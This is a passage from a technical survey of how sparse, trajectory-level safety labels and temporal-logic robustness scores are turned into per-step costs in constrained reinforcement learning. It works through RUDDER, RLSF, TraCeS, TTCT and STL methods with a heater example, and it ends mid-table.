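Suppose a supervisor watches complete runs and marks each one safe or unsafe. The supervisor need not know which step went wrong, and may not be able to write down the safety rule. Learned redistribution uses these labels to assign a cost to each step, so the learning algorithm no longer depends on a single cost at the end.

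### Charging the change in a prediction

The idea comes from work on delayed rewards. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent neural network to read an episode one step at a time and predict its total reward from the steps so far. Each step's reward is then the prediction after that step minus the prediction before it. They call this return decomposition.

The same method works for costs. For the overheating machine, a perfect predictor would put the chance of a violation at 0.10 after a1, 0.60 after a2, and 1 from a3 onwards. Each step's cost is the increase in that chance, so a1 gets 0.10, a2 gets 0.50, a3 gets 0.40, and a4 and a5 get 0.

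The agent always starts with normal heat, and the episode already had a 10 per cent chance of a violation before the agent acted, so a1 did not cause the 0.10 assigned to it. The first action is assigned the whole initial risk because the prediction counts as zero before the first step. The blame assigned to the other actions matches the blame from an accurate critic.

The policy can produce three kinds of episode, and the charges in each add up to its label:

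| Episode | a1 | Action at 74 | Action at 83 | Later actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High heat at 74 and at 83 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| High heat at 74, cooling at 83 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| No high heat at 74 | 0.10 | −0.10 | – | 0 | 0 |

Charges can be negative. An agent that takes a risk and then removes it gets its money back.

This matching of totals is called return equivalence. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that two decision problems have the same optimal policies if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. Potential-based shaping, a related technique, adds to the delayed reward, whereas RUDDER replaces it.

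With a perfect predictor, the charges that follow any action average zero, so the learner can judge an action by its own average charge without estimating future charges. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct an ordinary critic's errors grows exponentially with the delay. RUDDER improved a standard algorithm's scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

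The predictor can fail through a problem called "explaining away". If the last state reveals the outcome, a network can predict the total from that state alone, without using the actions that led there. The prediction then changes only at the end, so the cost is assigned only there. Safety data are prone to this problem because the last state of an unsafe run often shows the violation itself.

### Many ways to divide one label

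A single label doesn't determine the cost of each step. The heater's five actions could share a cost of 1 equally, or a4 could take all of it, and both divisions match the label. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* that there are far fewer trajectory labels than steps, so a model can fit the labels perfectly and still be of little use for training.

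Their method doesn't take differences between predictions. It learns a value for each state and action, and trains these values to add up to the episode's total. Adding up every step of a long episode is slow, so the method picks $K$ of the $T$ steps at random and scales up their sum. Written for a cost $C$, the error to minimise is

$$\Big(C(\tau) - \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2$$

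where $I$ is the random set of steps. A small sample predicts the total well only if the steps have similar values, so the sampling favours an even spread. With $K=1$, each step simply gets an equal share of the total, averaged over the episodes in which it appears.

Ren and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that received a single reward at the end of up to 1,000 steps. With $K=64$, their method generally learned faster than RUDDER and ended with better policies. Removing the preference for even values made results worse on most tasks. But the final reward in these tasks was a sum of per-step amounts, which suits the method.

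The heater's rule can't be written as a sum of costs that each depend only on the current reading and action. At the last step of an episode, choosing normal heat instead of cooling at 85 degrees breaks the rule if the previous reading was 81, but not if it was 76. With such costs, that choice would raise the total by the same amount in both cases. A predictor that reads the whole prefix can assign the two cases different costs.

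### Redistribution-based Cost Inference

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, applied return decomposition to CMDPs. Their agent learns offline, using only a fixed set of recorded runs. A person or an automatic monitor stopped each unsafe run at its first unsafe step, so its recording has a single cost of 1 at the end.

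A recurrent network $\hat C$ predicts the episode's cost from each prefix $\tau_{0:t}$. The cost of step $t$ is

$$\tilde c_t = \hat C(\tau_{0:t}) - \hat C(\tau_{0:t-1}) + \delta_t$$

The correction $\delta_t$ is zero until the last step, where it equals the true cost minus the final prediction. This makes the costs add up to the label even when the predictor is wrong. Suppose a poor predictor outputs 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70 after the heater's first four actions, and the monitor then stops the run. The changes are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 0.70. The correction adds the missing 0.30 to the cost of a4, so a4 gets the largest cost, 0.50, even though it was the correct action.

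Gelo and colleagues use return equivalence to derive a theorem about the constrained problem. Redistribution doesn't change any policy's expected total cost, so the same policies stay within the budget. For every $\lambda$, it also doesn't change the Lagrangian, which is the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the budget. The best policy and its multiplier therefore stay the same.

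The theorem holds for any predictor, including one that always outputs zero and so assigns the entire cost to a4. It guarantees that the goal of training is preserved, but not that the blame goes to the right steps. Gelo and colleagues acknowledge that prediction errors can make the credit assignment worse, but argue that, in practice, a critic learns more easily from many small costs than from one rare cost at the end.

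### Discounting and history

The proof adds up costs without discounting. Gelo and colleagues define the CMDP with a discount factor below 1, however, and their learning algorithm discounts future values. Moving a cost to an earlier step then makes it larger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the heater's original cost arrives at the fourth action and counts for $0.9^3 = 0.729$. After redistribution by a perfect predictor, the same run costs

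$$0.10 + 0.9\times 0.50 + 0.81\times 0.40 = 0.874$$

This can change which policies are allowed. A policy that always chooses high heat at 74 and always cools at 83 never breaks the rule, so its original cost is zero. If the predictor comes from recordings of the old policy, the redistributed cost is $0.10 + 0.45 - 0.486 = 0.064$, because the negative cost comes later than the positive ones and is discounted more. A budget of 0.05 would rule out this safe policy.

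Arjona-Medina and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming a discount factor of 1 in their algorithms. With a factor close to 1, the error is small if the cost is assigned only a few steps before the violation. The error grows when violations develop slowly, which is when redistribution is most useful.

The redistributed costs also depend on history. Gelo and colleagues formally define the cost as a function of the current state and action, but their formula uses the whole prefix. The same action in the same state can therefore have different costs in different runs. A critic given only the current state learns the average of these costs, and the averages may not add up to the label on each trajectory. Arjona-Medina and colleagues had already shown that an ideal redistribution generally depends on more than the current state and action. The remedy is to give the critic a summary of the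 earlier steps.

### Highway driving and robot reaching

Gelo and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In the first, a car drives through highway traffic and must not come within 0.2 units of another vehicle. In the second, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for a target and must keep its hand out of a spherical hazard. For each, they recorded 5,000 episodes from agents trained without regard to safety.

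They compared it with two other ways of using the same labels, with the same constrained learning algorithm for all three. The sparse baseline left the cost of 1 at the stopping point. The classifier baseline scored each state and action by whether it was likely to appear in an unsafe run and whether it was likely to be the stopping point.

Redistribution reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks, although Gelo and colleagues do not specify the baseline for that figure. On the highway task, the agent trained with redistribution earned rewards that did not differ significantly from those of an agent that ignored safety (p = 0.35), but with five training runs the test could have missed a moderate drop in reward.

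The learned critics help explain the improvement. With the sparse cost, the critic predicted almost no danger until the car reached the unsafe position. The classifier gave a warning only slightly earlier. After redistribution, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic, which gave the agent an incentive to change course sooner.

Gelo and colleagues ran two more tests on the highway with faulty labels. In one, they moved the stopping point by up to 15 steps in either direction. In the other, they swapped the safe and unsafe labels on a random 20 per cent of trajectories, and gave each safe trajectory now marked unsafe a random stopping point. Violation rates rose more sharply for both baselines than for redistribution. This may be partly because the predictor learns from the trajectory's label, which a misplaced stopping point doesn't change, while the sparse baseline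 assigns the cost to the wrong step.

Both safety rules concern a single moment, such as the hand entering the hazard. The agent may take many steps to reach that moment, but no harm accumulates and no condition has to last. The experiments are good evidence for earlier warnings, but they don't test rules like the heater's.

Gelo and colleagues add that their method finds statistical associations, not causal ones. It identifies risky situations, which may include harmless or even helpful actions. Suppose a human operator hears the heater straining and starts to cool it, but the recordings don't include the sound. Cooling would then predict violations, and the method would assign it a cost. The same concern arose with the sepsis records.

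### Giving every step its segment's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a simpler method, RLSF, that does not use a sequence model. An evaluator sees a trajectory in segments and labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. RLSF assumes that each combination of state and action is inherently safe or unsafe, and that the designer knows the cost limit.

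In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. Over a long segment this product shrinks towards zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on these labels. With enough data, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is safe equals the share of that step's appearances that are in safe segments. The method assigns the step a cost of 1 if this share is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

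If the evaluator labels whole heater episodes, normal heat at 70 gets a cost of 0 because it appears in an unsafe episode one time in ten. High heat at 74 appears in unsafe episodes six times in ten and gets a cost of 1. High heat at 83 and cooling at 92 also get a cost of 1 each, the latter because the machine only reaches 92 in episodes that break the rule. One violation has then produced a total cost of at least 3, and cooling, the correct action, gets the same cost as each mistake.

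Chirra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with enough feedback, the classifier may label safe steps as unsafe but never misses unsafe ones. A policy that meets the limit on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost. Shorter segments make these errors less likely, but only one-step segments are certain to remove them, and those require the evaluator to label every step by hand.

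### TraCeS

*TraCeS* keeps the product of per-step safety probabilities that RLSF abandoned. It builds on Low and Kumar's safety model, which computes this product by adding up each step's log-probability of being safe. That model needed about 400,000 recorded trajectories per task, labeled by a script. TraCeS instead collects labels while the agent trains, choosing the trajectories whose estimated cost is most uncertain relative to the size of the estimate.

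It also doesn't need a cost function or a limit. The supervisor only has to judge whether a run has broken the rule by a given point. Low and colleagues assume that violations are irreversible, and give crashes, forbidden regions and used-up safety budgets as examples. The heater's rule fits this assumption too, as long as the label records whether three hot readings in a row have ever occurred.

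The model estimates the probability that a prefix has not yet broken the rule. Under the assumption, this probability can only stay the same or fall as the prefix grows. TraCeS gives each step a factor $p_t$ between 0 and 1, the fraction of the probability that remains after it. The factors multiply to give the whole trajectory's probability of being acceptable, and their logarithms become costs:

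$$\hat P(\text{acceptable}) = \prod_t p_t, \qquad \tilde c_t = -\log p_t$$

A factor of 1 gives a cost of 0, and a factor of 0.5 gives a cost of 0.69. To keep training stable, the method caps each step's cost at 7, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.001.

The designer chooses the share $q$ of trajectories that must be acceptable, and Low and colleagues use 0.9. This is a condition on an average of products, whereas a CMDP needs a sum of costs. Jensen's inequality connects them, because the average of a set of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of their average. A policy therefore meets the target, according to the model, if

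$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big] \le -\log q$$

With $q = 0.9$, the budget is 0.105. The new condition is stricter than the original, sometimes much stricter. If the model is confident and assigns the full cost of 7 to each violation and zero otherwise, the undiscounted budget allows violations in only 1.5 per cent of episodes instead of 10 per cent. Low and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the two conditions, but note that the bound can be very loose for long episodes.

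The strictness seems to help in practice. Low and Kumar used the same inequality in their earlier method, and a version that set the multiplier $\lambda$ from the original condition failed to reach the 90 per cent target on any task.

### Twelve tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated driving, flying and walking tasks. They generated the labels from a hidden cost with a limit of 25. The table covers five of the tasks and lists average reward, then average hidden cost. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard CMDP algorithm, used the true cost and limit, while RLSF used only the limit.

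| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 18.3; 23.5 | 14.3; 33.8 | 17.4; 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313; 14.4 | 2,221; 5.8 | 2,885; 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008; 2.1 | 2,469; 0.5 | 2,373; 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046; 29.1 | 1,578; 20.4 | 1,611; 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682; 10.3 | 2,798; 0.3 | 2,211; 24.1 |

TraCeS kept the average cost below 25 on all 12 tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded 25 on five, even though it was given the true cost. A simpler method designed to learn a cost and a limit together exceeded 25 on seven. Because these are averages over episodes, they don't show whether 90 per cent of trajectories were acceptable, the condition TraCeS is meant to enforce.

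On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TraCeS earned about a fifth less reward than PPO-Lagrangian and also had higher costs. Ordinary caution would have lowered both reward and costs. A learned cost that discourages the wrong actions could produce this pattern, but so could an unstable training signal. TraCeS had no such loss of reward on Hopper. With only 1,000 labelled trajectories, its reward on Walker2d fell further, to 1,657.

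RLSF did better than TraCeS on Walker2d, but it used about 15,200 labelled trajectories, compared with 5,700 for TraCeS. RLSF also incurred very low costs on several tasks, which is consistent with Chirra and colleagues' proof that it tends to overestimate costs.

In most of these experiments, TraCeS had far more than one label per trajectory. Low and colleagues labelled the prefix every 20 steps on eight tasks and every 5 steps on the other four, so a walking episode of 1,000 steps could have 50 labels. They also trained the model on existing data before the agent started learning.

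A separate experiment used only a single label at the end of each trajectory, on four tasks with 5,000 labelled trajectories each. The average cost stayed within the limit on Ant (16.6) and CarRun (6.2), slightly exceeded it on AntRun (26.6), and was twice the limit on HalfCheetah (50.8). One label per trajectory can therefore be enough, but it is not reliable.

Wrong labels also worsened results on some tasks. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, Hopper's average cost rose from 18 to 34 when 5 per cent of the labels were wrong, and to 49 when 20 per cent were wrong. Ant stayed within the cost limit at both error rates.

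In a small study, a person labelled each trajectory by whether HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. After training on 100 labelled trajectories per run, TraCeS kept it upright in 67 per cent of test episodes, compared with 50 per cent for RLSF. Each figure comes from only 30 episodes.

### Blame that peaks at the threshold

Low and colleagues also checked which steps received high learned costs, using two measures based on the hidden cost. The first divides the average learned cost on steps with no hidden cost by the average over the whole trajectory. A ratio below 1 means harmless steps receive less blame than average. The second takes five-step windows around the point where the total hidden cost crosses 25, and divides the average learned cost in each window by the trajectory's average. A ratio above 1 near the crossing means blame concentrates there.

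TraCeS generally did well on both measures, and Low and colleagues conclude that it identifies what drove the rejection. The first measure supports this, since a method that spread the cost evenly would score 1. The second is weaker evidence, because a peak where the cost crosses the threshold shows that the model has detected the violation, but the steps that caused it may be spread over the whole episode. In the walking tasks, for example, each step above the speed limit has a hidden cost of 1. The 26th such step crosses the threshold, but slowing down on any one of the earlier 25 would also have kept the total at 25.

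The training labels push the model towards such a peak, because the correct label changes at the crossing. Suppose a supervisor labels the heater's run after every reading. The rule is unbroken after a1, a2 and a3, and the label changes at a4. A perfect TraCeS model would therefore give a4 a factor near zero and the other actions a factor of 1, putting the whole cost on the decision to cool. RUDDER's predictor differs because it estimates whether the episode will end in a violation, and that estimate rises at a2 and a3.

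With a single label at the end, the cost is less closely tied to the crossing. High heat at 83 always leads to a violation, so the model can fit every label by putting the whole cost on a3, on a4, or on both in any proportion. It still cannot put any cost on a2, because some episodes with high heat at 74 end safely, and their factors must all be 1 to match the label. TraCeS cannot remove a cost once it is assigned, so a cost for high heat at 74 would remain even if the agent cooled at 83.

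The method can still be useful for training because the policy update does not use the learned costs alone. Low and colleagues pass these costs to PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost critic estimates the costs still to come. They give both the critic and the policy the model's summary of the past. With an accurate critic, a2 and a3 receive the blame even if the whole cost is assigned to a4, just as they do with terminal attribution at the violation point. The critic may therefore be doing much of the credit assignment. Low and colleagues present the learned costs as useful signals for control and do not claim to recover the true cost of each step.

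### Costs from written rules

A learned cost sometimes falls on an earlier step that made the violation possible. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained agents to follow more than 200 rules written in ordinary language. Some rules limit how often the agent may touch lava, others forbid a sequence of actions, and others give it a number of health points to spend. Many violations of these rules unfold over several steps, unlike those in Gelo and colleagues' tests.

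TTCT encodes the rule with a language model and the trajectory with a second network. It trains both so that a trajectory and a rule it breaks have similar encodings. When the similarity passes a threshold, it assigns a cost of 1 for a violation. For each step before that, a third network assigns a cost between 0 and 1, based on how closely the trajectory so far relates to the rule.

In one example, the rule forbids stepping on grass after touching lava. The agent steps on grass, which is allowed, then on lava, and later on grass again. TTCT assigns relatively large costs to the steps on lava, even though the second visit to the grass completes the violation. It also assigns small, rising costs as the agent approaches the grass.

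Dong and colleagues compared agents trained on TTCT's costs with agents trained on the true cost, which was given only when a violation occurred and the episode ended. They tested three constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, each in a grid world and a robot navigation task. In all six comparisons, the agents trained on TTCT's costs committed fewer violations and earned similar or higher rewards. With PPO-Lagrangian in the grid world, the violation rate was 28 per cent with TTCT's costs and 61 per cent with the true cost.

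They then removed the per-step costs but kept the violation detector. Violations rose in five of the six comparisons. With PPO-Lagrangian in the grid world, for example, they rose from 28 to 56 per cent. In the sixth comparison, violations fell from 48 to 43 per cent, but the reward fell by almost half. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the costs on earlier steps.

It is less clear that the placement of those costs reduced violations. TTCT is not return-equivalent, because it adds the step costs to the cost of 1 for the violation. It trains the step costs to match a total that another network predicts from the text of the rule, and no label determines that total. The agents therefore faced a larger overall cost as well as an earlier one, and the larger cost alone could have prevented some violations. Spreading the same extra cost evenly over the steps would separate the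 two effects.

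## What does a temporal-logic robustness score blame?

A designer who can write the safety rule in a formal language does not need to learn a cost function from labels. A program can calculate from the formula alone by how much a trajectory kept or broke the rule. This number, the robustness degree, is positive for a trajectory that satisfies the formula and negative for one that violates it.

The usual language is signal temporal logic (STL). Its formulas start from comparisons such as "the temperature is at most 80", join them with "and", "or" and "not", and add three operators with time limits. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every step of an interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one or more steps. "A until B" requires B to come true within the interval and A to hold at every step before that. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement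 Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015), the agent learns by maximising the robustness degree of such a formula.

The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards. At step $t$, the comparison $x \le c$ has the score $c - x_t$, and the operators combine scores as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\text{not } A) &= -\rho(A)\\
\rho(A \text{ and } B) &= \min(\rho(A), \rho(B))\\
\rho(A \text{ or } B) &= \max(\rho(A), \rho(B))\\
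\rho(\text{always } A) &= \min \text{ of } \rho(A) \text{ over the interval}\\
\rho(\text{eventually } A) &= \max \text{ of } \rho(A) \text{ over the interval}
\end{aligned}$$

For "A until B", each step at which B might come true gets a score equal to the smaller of B's score at that step and A's lowest score before it. The formula's score is the largest of these.

The heater's rule forbids three consecutive readings above 80. In other words, every window of three readings must contain one that is at most 80. With the six readings numbered from 0 to 5, the windows start at readings 0 to 3, and the formula is

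$$\text{always}_{[0,3]}\ \text{eventually}_{[0,2]}\ (x \le 80)$$

| Window | 80 minus each reading | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 70, 74, 83 | 10, 6, −3 | 10 |
| 74, 83, 92 | 6, −3, −12 | 6 |
| 83, 92, 85 | −3, −12, −5 | −3 |
| 92, 85, 78 | −12, −5, 2 | 2 |

The smallest number in the last column is −3, so the run has a robustness of −3.

### One reading decides the score

The −3 comes entirely from the reading of 83. If the machine had reached 120 degrees instead of 92, the score would still be −3. A second, milder violation later in the episode would not change it either. This effect is called masking. A minimum or maximum equals one of its terms, so changes in the others have no effect until one of them becomes the new minimum or maximum.

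Each operator bases its score on one moment and masks the rest. "Always" uses the worst moment, as a designer would probably expect, while "eventually" uses the moment that came closest to success. In the window that broke the rule, 83 determines the score because it was the closest of the three hot readings to 80.

The score is a single number for the whole trajectory, but its derivative identifies a specific reading. Raising the 83-degree reading by one degree lowers the score by one, while small changes to the other five readings have no effect.

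Turning this into blame for actions takes another step, because each reading depends on the ones before it. If a1 or a2 had added one degree less, the 83 would have been 82 and the score −2, so the derivative assigns them equal blame. It assigns none to a3, because one degree less heat there would have produced readings of 91 and 84, and 83 would still be the closest to 80. Yet a3 was the last chance to prevent the violation. Cooling then and at every later step would have raised the score from −3 to 6. The derivative doesn't reflect this because it measures only the effect of small changes.

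Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, argue that masking can also be useful because it concentrates learning on the subtask that currently limits the score. But they warn that it makes the score sensitive to units. If one condition varies on a larger scale than the others, the agent may focus only on that condition. In their robot experiment, the gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled it to match the other conditions.

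*Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2020) includes a cart-pole task that shows the problem. The cart must stay within 0.1 units of the centre while its pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical. The position condition caps the score at 0.1, and the pole's angle affects the score only when the angle's margin is smaller than the position's.

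### From a score to a reward

The simplest method gives the score as a reward once, when the episode ends. This is terminal attribution with a graded score instead of a 0 or 1. Li and colleagues' algorithm gave each sampled trajectory a weight that grew with its score, and used that weight to update the policy at every step. In the heater example, all five actions would have had the same weight.

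A critic can divide a terminal score between actions, but the proportions change when the score measures a margin. Suppose the heater's agent cools at every step after its last heating action. An episode scores 13 if the agent never chooses high heat, 6 if it chooses high heat at 74 and cools at 83, and −3 if it chooses high heat both times. With an accurate critic, a2 lowers the expected score by 10.3 and a3 lowers it by 3.6. With a penalty of 1 per violation, the blame was 0.50 and 0.40. Most of a2's extra blame is for using up a margin that the rule never required. If the designer counts every positive score as zero, the blame becomes 1.5 and 1.2, the same proportions as with the penalty.

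Another option is to score each window as it closes. The agent then needs to remember earlier readings, since they determine whether a reading of 85 completes a violation. Jones and colleagues replaced each state with the last $\tau$ states, where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to evaluate the inner part of the formula. For the heater, that is three readings. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with $\tau$. For some other temporal logics, an automaton can keep this record instead, but they note that STL's time limits make one difficult to build.

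Standard algorithms also add rewards up, whereas "always" takes a minimum. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) handles this by giving the agent a reward of $-e^{-\beta\rho_t}$ when window $t$ closes, where $\rho_t$ is the window's score and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The exponential makes the worst window dominate the sum. With $\beta = 1$, the penalties for the heater's four windows are 0.00005, 0.002, 20.1 and 0.14. Nearly all of the penalty arrives with the reading of 85, so the immediate blame falls on a4, the correct decision to cool, and a critic has to carry it back to earlier actions.

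The third option is to bound the final score while the episode is still running. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard monitor, which calculates the highest and lowest scores that any continuation could produce. Once the upper bound is negative, the trajectory has broken the rule. The table shows the upper bound for the heater, first allowing any later readings and then allowing only those the heater can produce.

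| After | Upper bound, any reading possible | Upper bound, given the heater's settings |
|---|---|---|
| start: 70 | unlimited | 24 |
| a1: 74 | unlimited | 13 |
| a2: 83 | 10 | 6 |
| a3: 92 | 6 | −3 |
| a4: 85 | −3 | −3 |
| a5: 78 | −3 | −3 |

If each action's cost were the drop in the first bound, a4's cost would be 9 and a3's only 4. The standard monitor allows for continuations that the machine cannot produce, such as a fall from 92 to 20 degrees, so it detects the violation only once it is complete. The second bound turns negative at a3, the point of no return. But computing it requires a model of the machine and a search for the best continuation, so it closely resembles the values that Fatemi and colleagues used to find dead-ends.

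Kapoor and colleagues use a model similarly, but to choose the next action rather than to assign blame for past ones. Their method learns to predict how the system responds, searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted robustness, carries out the first action and then plans again. With a horizon of ten steps, it kept the pole balanced for the full 200 steps in every reported run. The horizon has to reach past the point of no return. A planner at 83 degrees that looked only one step ahead would predict no violation from choosing high heat.

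The score does not measure how late an action is. Suppose a valve must be 95 per cent closed within ten steps of an alarm, and by the tenth step it is 40 per cent closed. The score is −55 whether the valve closes one step late or never. Wang and colleagues therefore also use temporal robustness, which measures how far a trajectory could shift in time before it stopped satisfying the formula. They train the agent to maximise the probability of tolerating a delay of up to $\delta$ steps, which adds $\delta$ steps to the history the agent must store.

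### Does partial credit help an agent learn?

Jones and colleagues compared two objectives on a simulated robot that moved between regions of a small map. One agent maximised the probability of satisfying the formula, and the other maximised expected robustness. In the first task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for the next few. After 300 training episodes, both agents satisfied the formula in every test run, with similar average robustness (0.23 and 0.26).

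In the second, harder task, the robot had to enter both a blue and a green region every four time units for 12 units. After 1,200 episodes, the agent trained on robustness always satisfied the formula, with an average score of 0.105. The agent trained on probability never satisfied it and averaged −0.643.

Jones and colleagues attribute the difference to partial credit. A run that almost alternates between the regions in time gets no credit under the probability objective, so that agent searches more or less at random until it succeeds. Under the robustness objective, the same run scores higher than one that fails badly. With unlimited training, the agent trained on probability would have satisfied the formula at least as often as the one trained on robustness. The experiment therefore shows that the robustness objective speeds up learning, not that it is the better objective, and it compares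 only one trained policy of each kind per task.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on continuous movements with a simulated three-joint arm. The first task was to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles, and the second was to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. They compared robustness with two handmade rewards, one that gave fixed amounts for events such as reaching a goal and one based on distances. On the first task, a well-tuned distance reward did about as well as robustness. On the second, robustness did considerably better than both, and the arm learned nothing useful from the fixed amounts. They measured success by robustness itself, which favours the agent trained on it, although a positive score guarantees that the arm completed the task.

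They then trained a real Baxter robot to put bread in a toaster. The formula required it to avoid the table and the toaster's body, reach the slot, and keep its gripper closed until then and open afterwards. The robot succeeded in all ten test trials. When trained with a handmade reward instead, it failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. That reward added up three terms with hand-tuned weights, and a thorough search for better weights was not feasible on a physical robot.

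Neither study needed precise blame within a trajectory. Li and colleagues gave the handmade rewards the advantage of step-by-step updates based on the reward still to come, but this improved results only slightly. In both studies, the score helped because it ranked failed trajectories by how close they came to success. It is less clear that such a ranking would be enough for violations that take thousands of steps to develop, since the arm's longest episodes had 500 steps.

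### A high average can hide violations

Suppose one policy has a robustness of +1 in every episode, and another has +10 or −1 with equal chance. The second averages 4.5, so an agent that maximises expected robustness will prefer it, even though it breaks the rule in half of its episodes. With the heater, the agent would accept one-degree violations in those episodes in exchange for a ten-degree margin in the others.

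Jones and colleagues offer a proof that this cannot happen under certain conditions, at least for formulas that begin with "eventually". They assume that scores are bounded, that each stored history either always satisfies the inner condition or never does, and that histories closer to satisfying it tend to score at least as well. But the gamble can meet all three conditions. Suppose a robot must eventually enter a target region. One action takes it just inside the edge, for a score of +1. The other takes it to the centre half the time, for +10, and otherwise leaves it outside, for −1. The second action has the higher expected robustness but half the chance of success. The proof fails because it holds the average margins of successes and failures fixed while the probability of success changes. In this example, the choice of action changes both the margins and the probability.

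Capping each episode's score at +1 removes the incentive to gamble, because the gamble then averages 0 and the safe policy scores higher. The exponential reward has a similar effect. With $\beta = 1$ and one window per episode, the gamble has an expected penalty of 1.36, compared with 0.37 for the safe policy.

A capped score still doesn't measure how often violations happen. With a cap at zero, a policy that misses by 100 in one episode out of a hundred averages −1, which is worse than the −0.5 average of a policy that misses by 1 in every second episode. A penalty of 1 per violation limits how often violations happen, but it gives up the partial credit that made the score attractive.

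### Smoothing the minimum and maximum

Several researchers have tried to reduce masking by replacing the minimum and maximum with functions that depend on every term. The most common replacement is log-sum-exp:

$$\max(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{\beta x_i}, \qquad \min(x_1,\dots,x_n) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_i e^{-\beta x_i}$$

The derivative of the smoothed maximum with respect to $x_i$ is $e^{\beta x_i}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all readings. Every reading therefore gets some of the blame, and a smaller $\beta$ spreads it more evenly.

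Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, compare two other measures with the exact minimum. One is the arithmetic-geometric mean. If every part of an "and" succeeds, this measure adds 1 to each part's score, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts 1. If any part fails, it averages the shortfalls, counting successes as zero. For "or" and "eventually", it reverses the signs before and after the calculation. The table shows, in rounded percentages, how the derivative divides the blame among the heater's readings.

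| Measure | 70 | 74 | 83 | 92 | 85 | 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum and maximum | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, $\beta = 1$ | 0 | 0 | 87 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| Log-sum-exp, $\beta = 0.1$ | 6 | 18 | 24 | 13 | 22 | 17 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 51 | 16 | 34 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the harmless readings of 70, 74 and 78 together get 41 per cent of the blame. The arithmetic-geometric mean assigns blame only to the three readings that broke the rule. Its score also depends on how hot the machine became, so raising the 92 to 120 lowers the score from −1.4 to −2.2. But the hottest reading still gets the least blame, because "eventually" gives the most weight to the reading closest to success.

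Smoothing can also change the sign of the score. *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) proves a bound on the error of log-sum-exp. The bound depends on the number of terms and shrinks as $\beta$ grows. For the heater, it puts the smoothed score between −4.4 and −1.9 when $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0.1$, the range is −16.9 to 8.0, so the bound no longer guarantees that a violation has a negative score.

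Their method uses the derivative directly. It shifts each recorded trajectory a little in the direction that raises its smoothed score, then adjusts the policy to make trajectories like the improved ones more likely. They tested it on a simulated car with 50 rounds of training and 40 episodes per round. When the car had to reach one goal and avoid an obstacle, the method did about as well as an algorithm that used the exact score as a terminal reward. When the car had to visit three goals in order, the method learned faster than that algorithm and ended with a better policy. Larger values of $\beta$ helped, with diminishing gains.

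This is some evidence for blame at the level of single readings, but the two algorithms differed in other ways. The shifted trajectories also don't account for how the car moves, so they are realistic only if they stay close to the recorded ones. In the formula printed for the easier task, the smoothed score sums the car's distance from the goal over every step. That rewards being at the goal throughout the episode, but the rule only requires the car to reach it eventually.

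Varnai and Dimarogonas designed their own measure to keep the correct sign and still respond to every part of an "and". When all parts succeed, it is a weighted average,

$$\frac{w_1\rho_1 + \dots + w_n\rho_n}{w_1 + \dots + w_n}, \qquad w_i = \exp\big(\nu\,(1 - \rho_i/\rho_{\min})\big)$$

which gives the most weight to the lowest score, $\rho_{\min}$. A similar formula covers failures. A larger $\nu$ brings the measure closer to the exact minimum.

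They prove that any measure with all the properties they want must sometimes fall when one of its parts improves. In the heater example, at their setting of $\nu = 3$, lowering the third hot reading from 85 to 84 changes the score from −3.22 to −3.25. The agent would lose a little reward for cooling the machine slightly more.

In their experiment, a simulated robot had to keep returning to two nearby regions, visiting each at least once every four seconds. One of the two obvious routes required the robot to move faster than it could. The experiment included 25 training runs for each combination of measure and guidance, where guidance means a built-in controller that nudges the robot towards the right timing. The table shows how often the robot found a feasible route.

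| Measure | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
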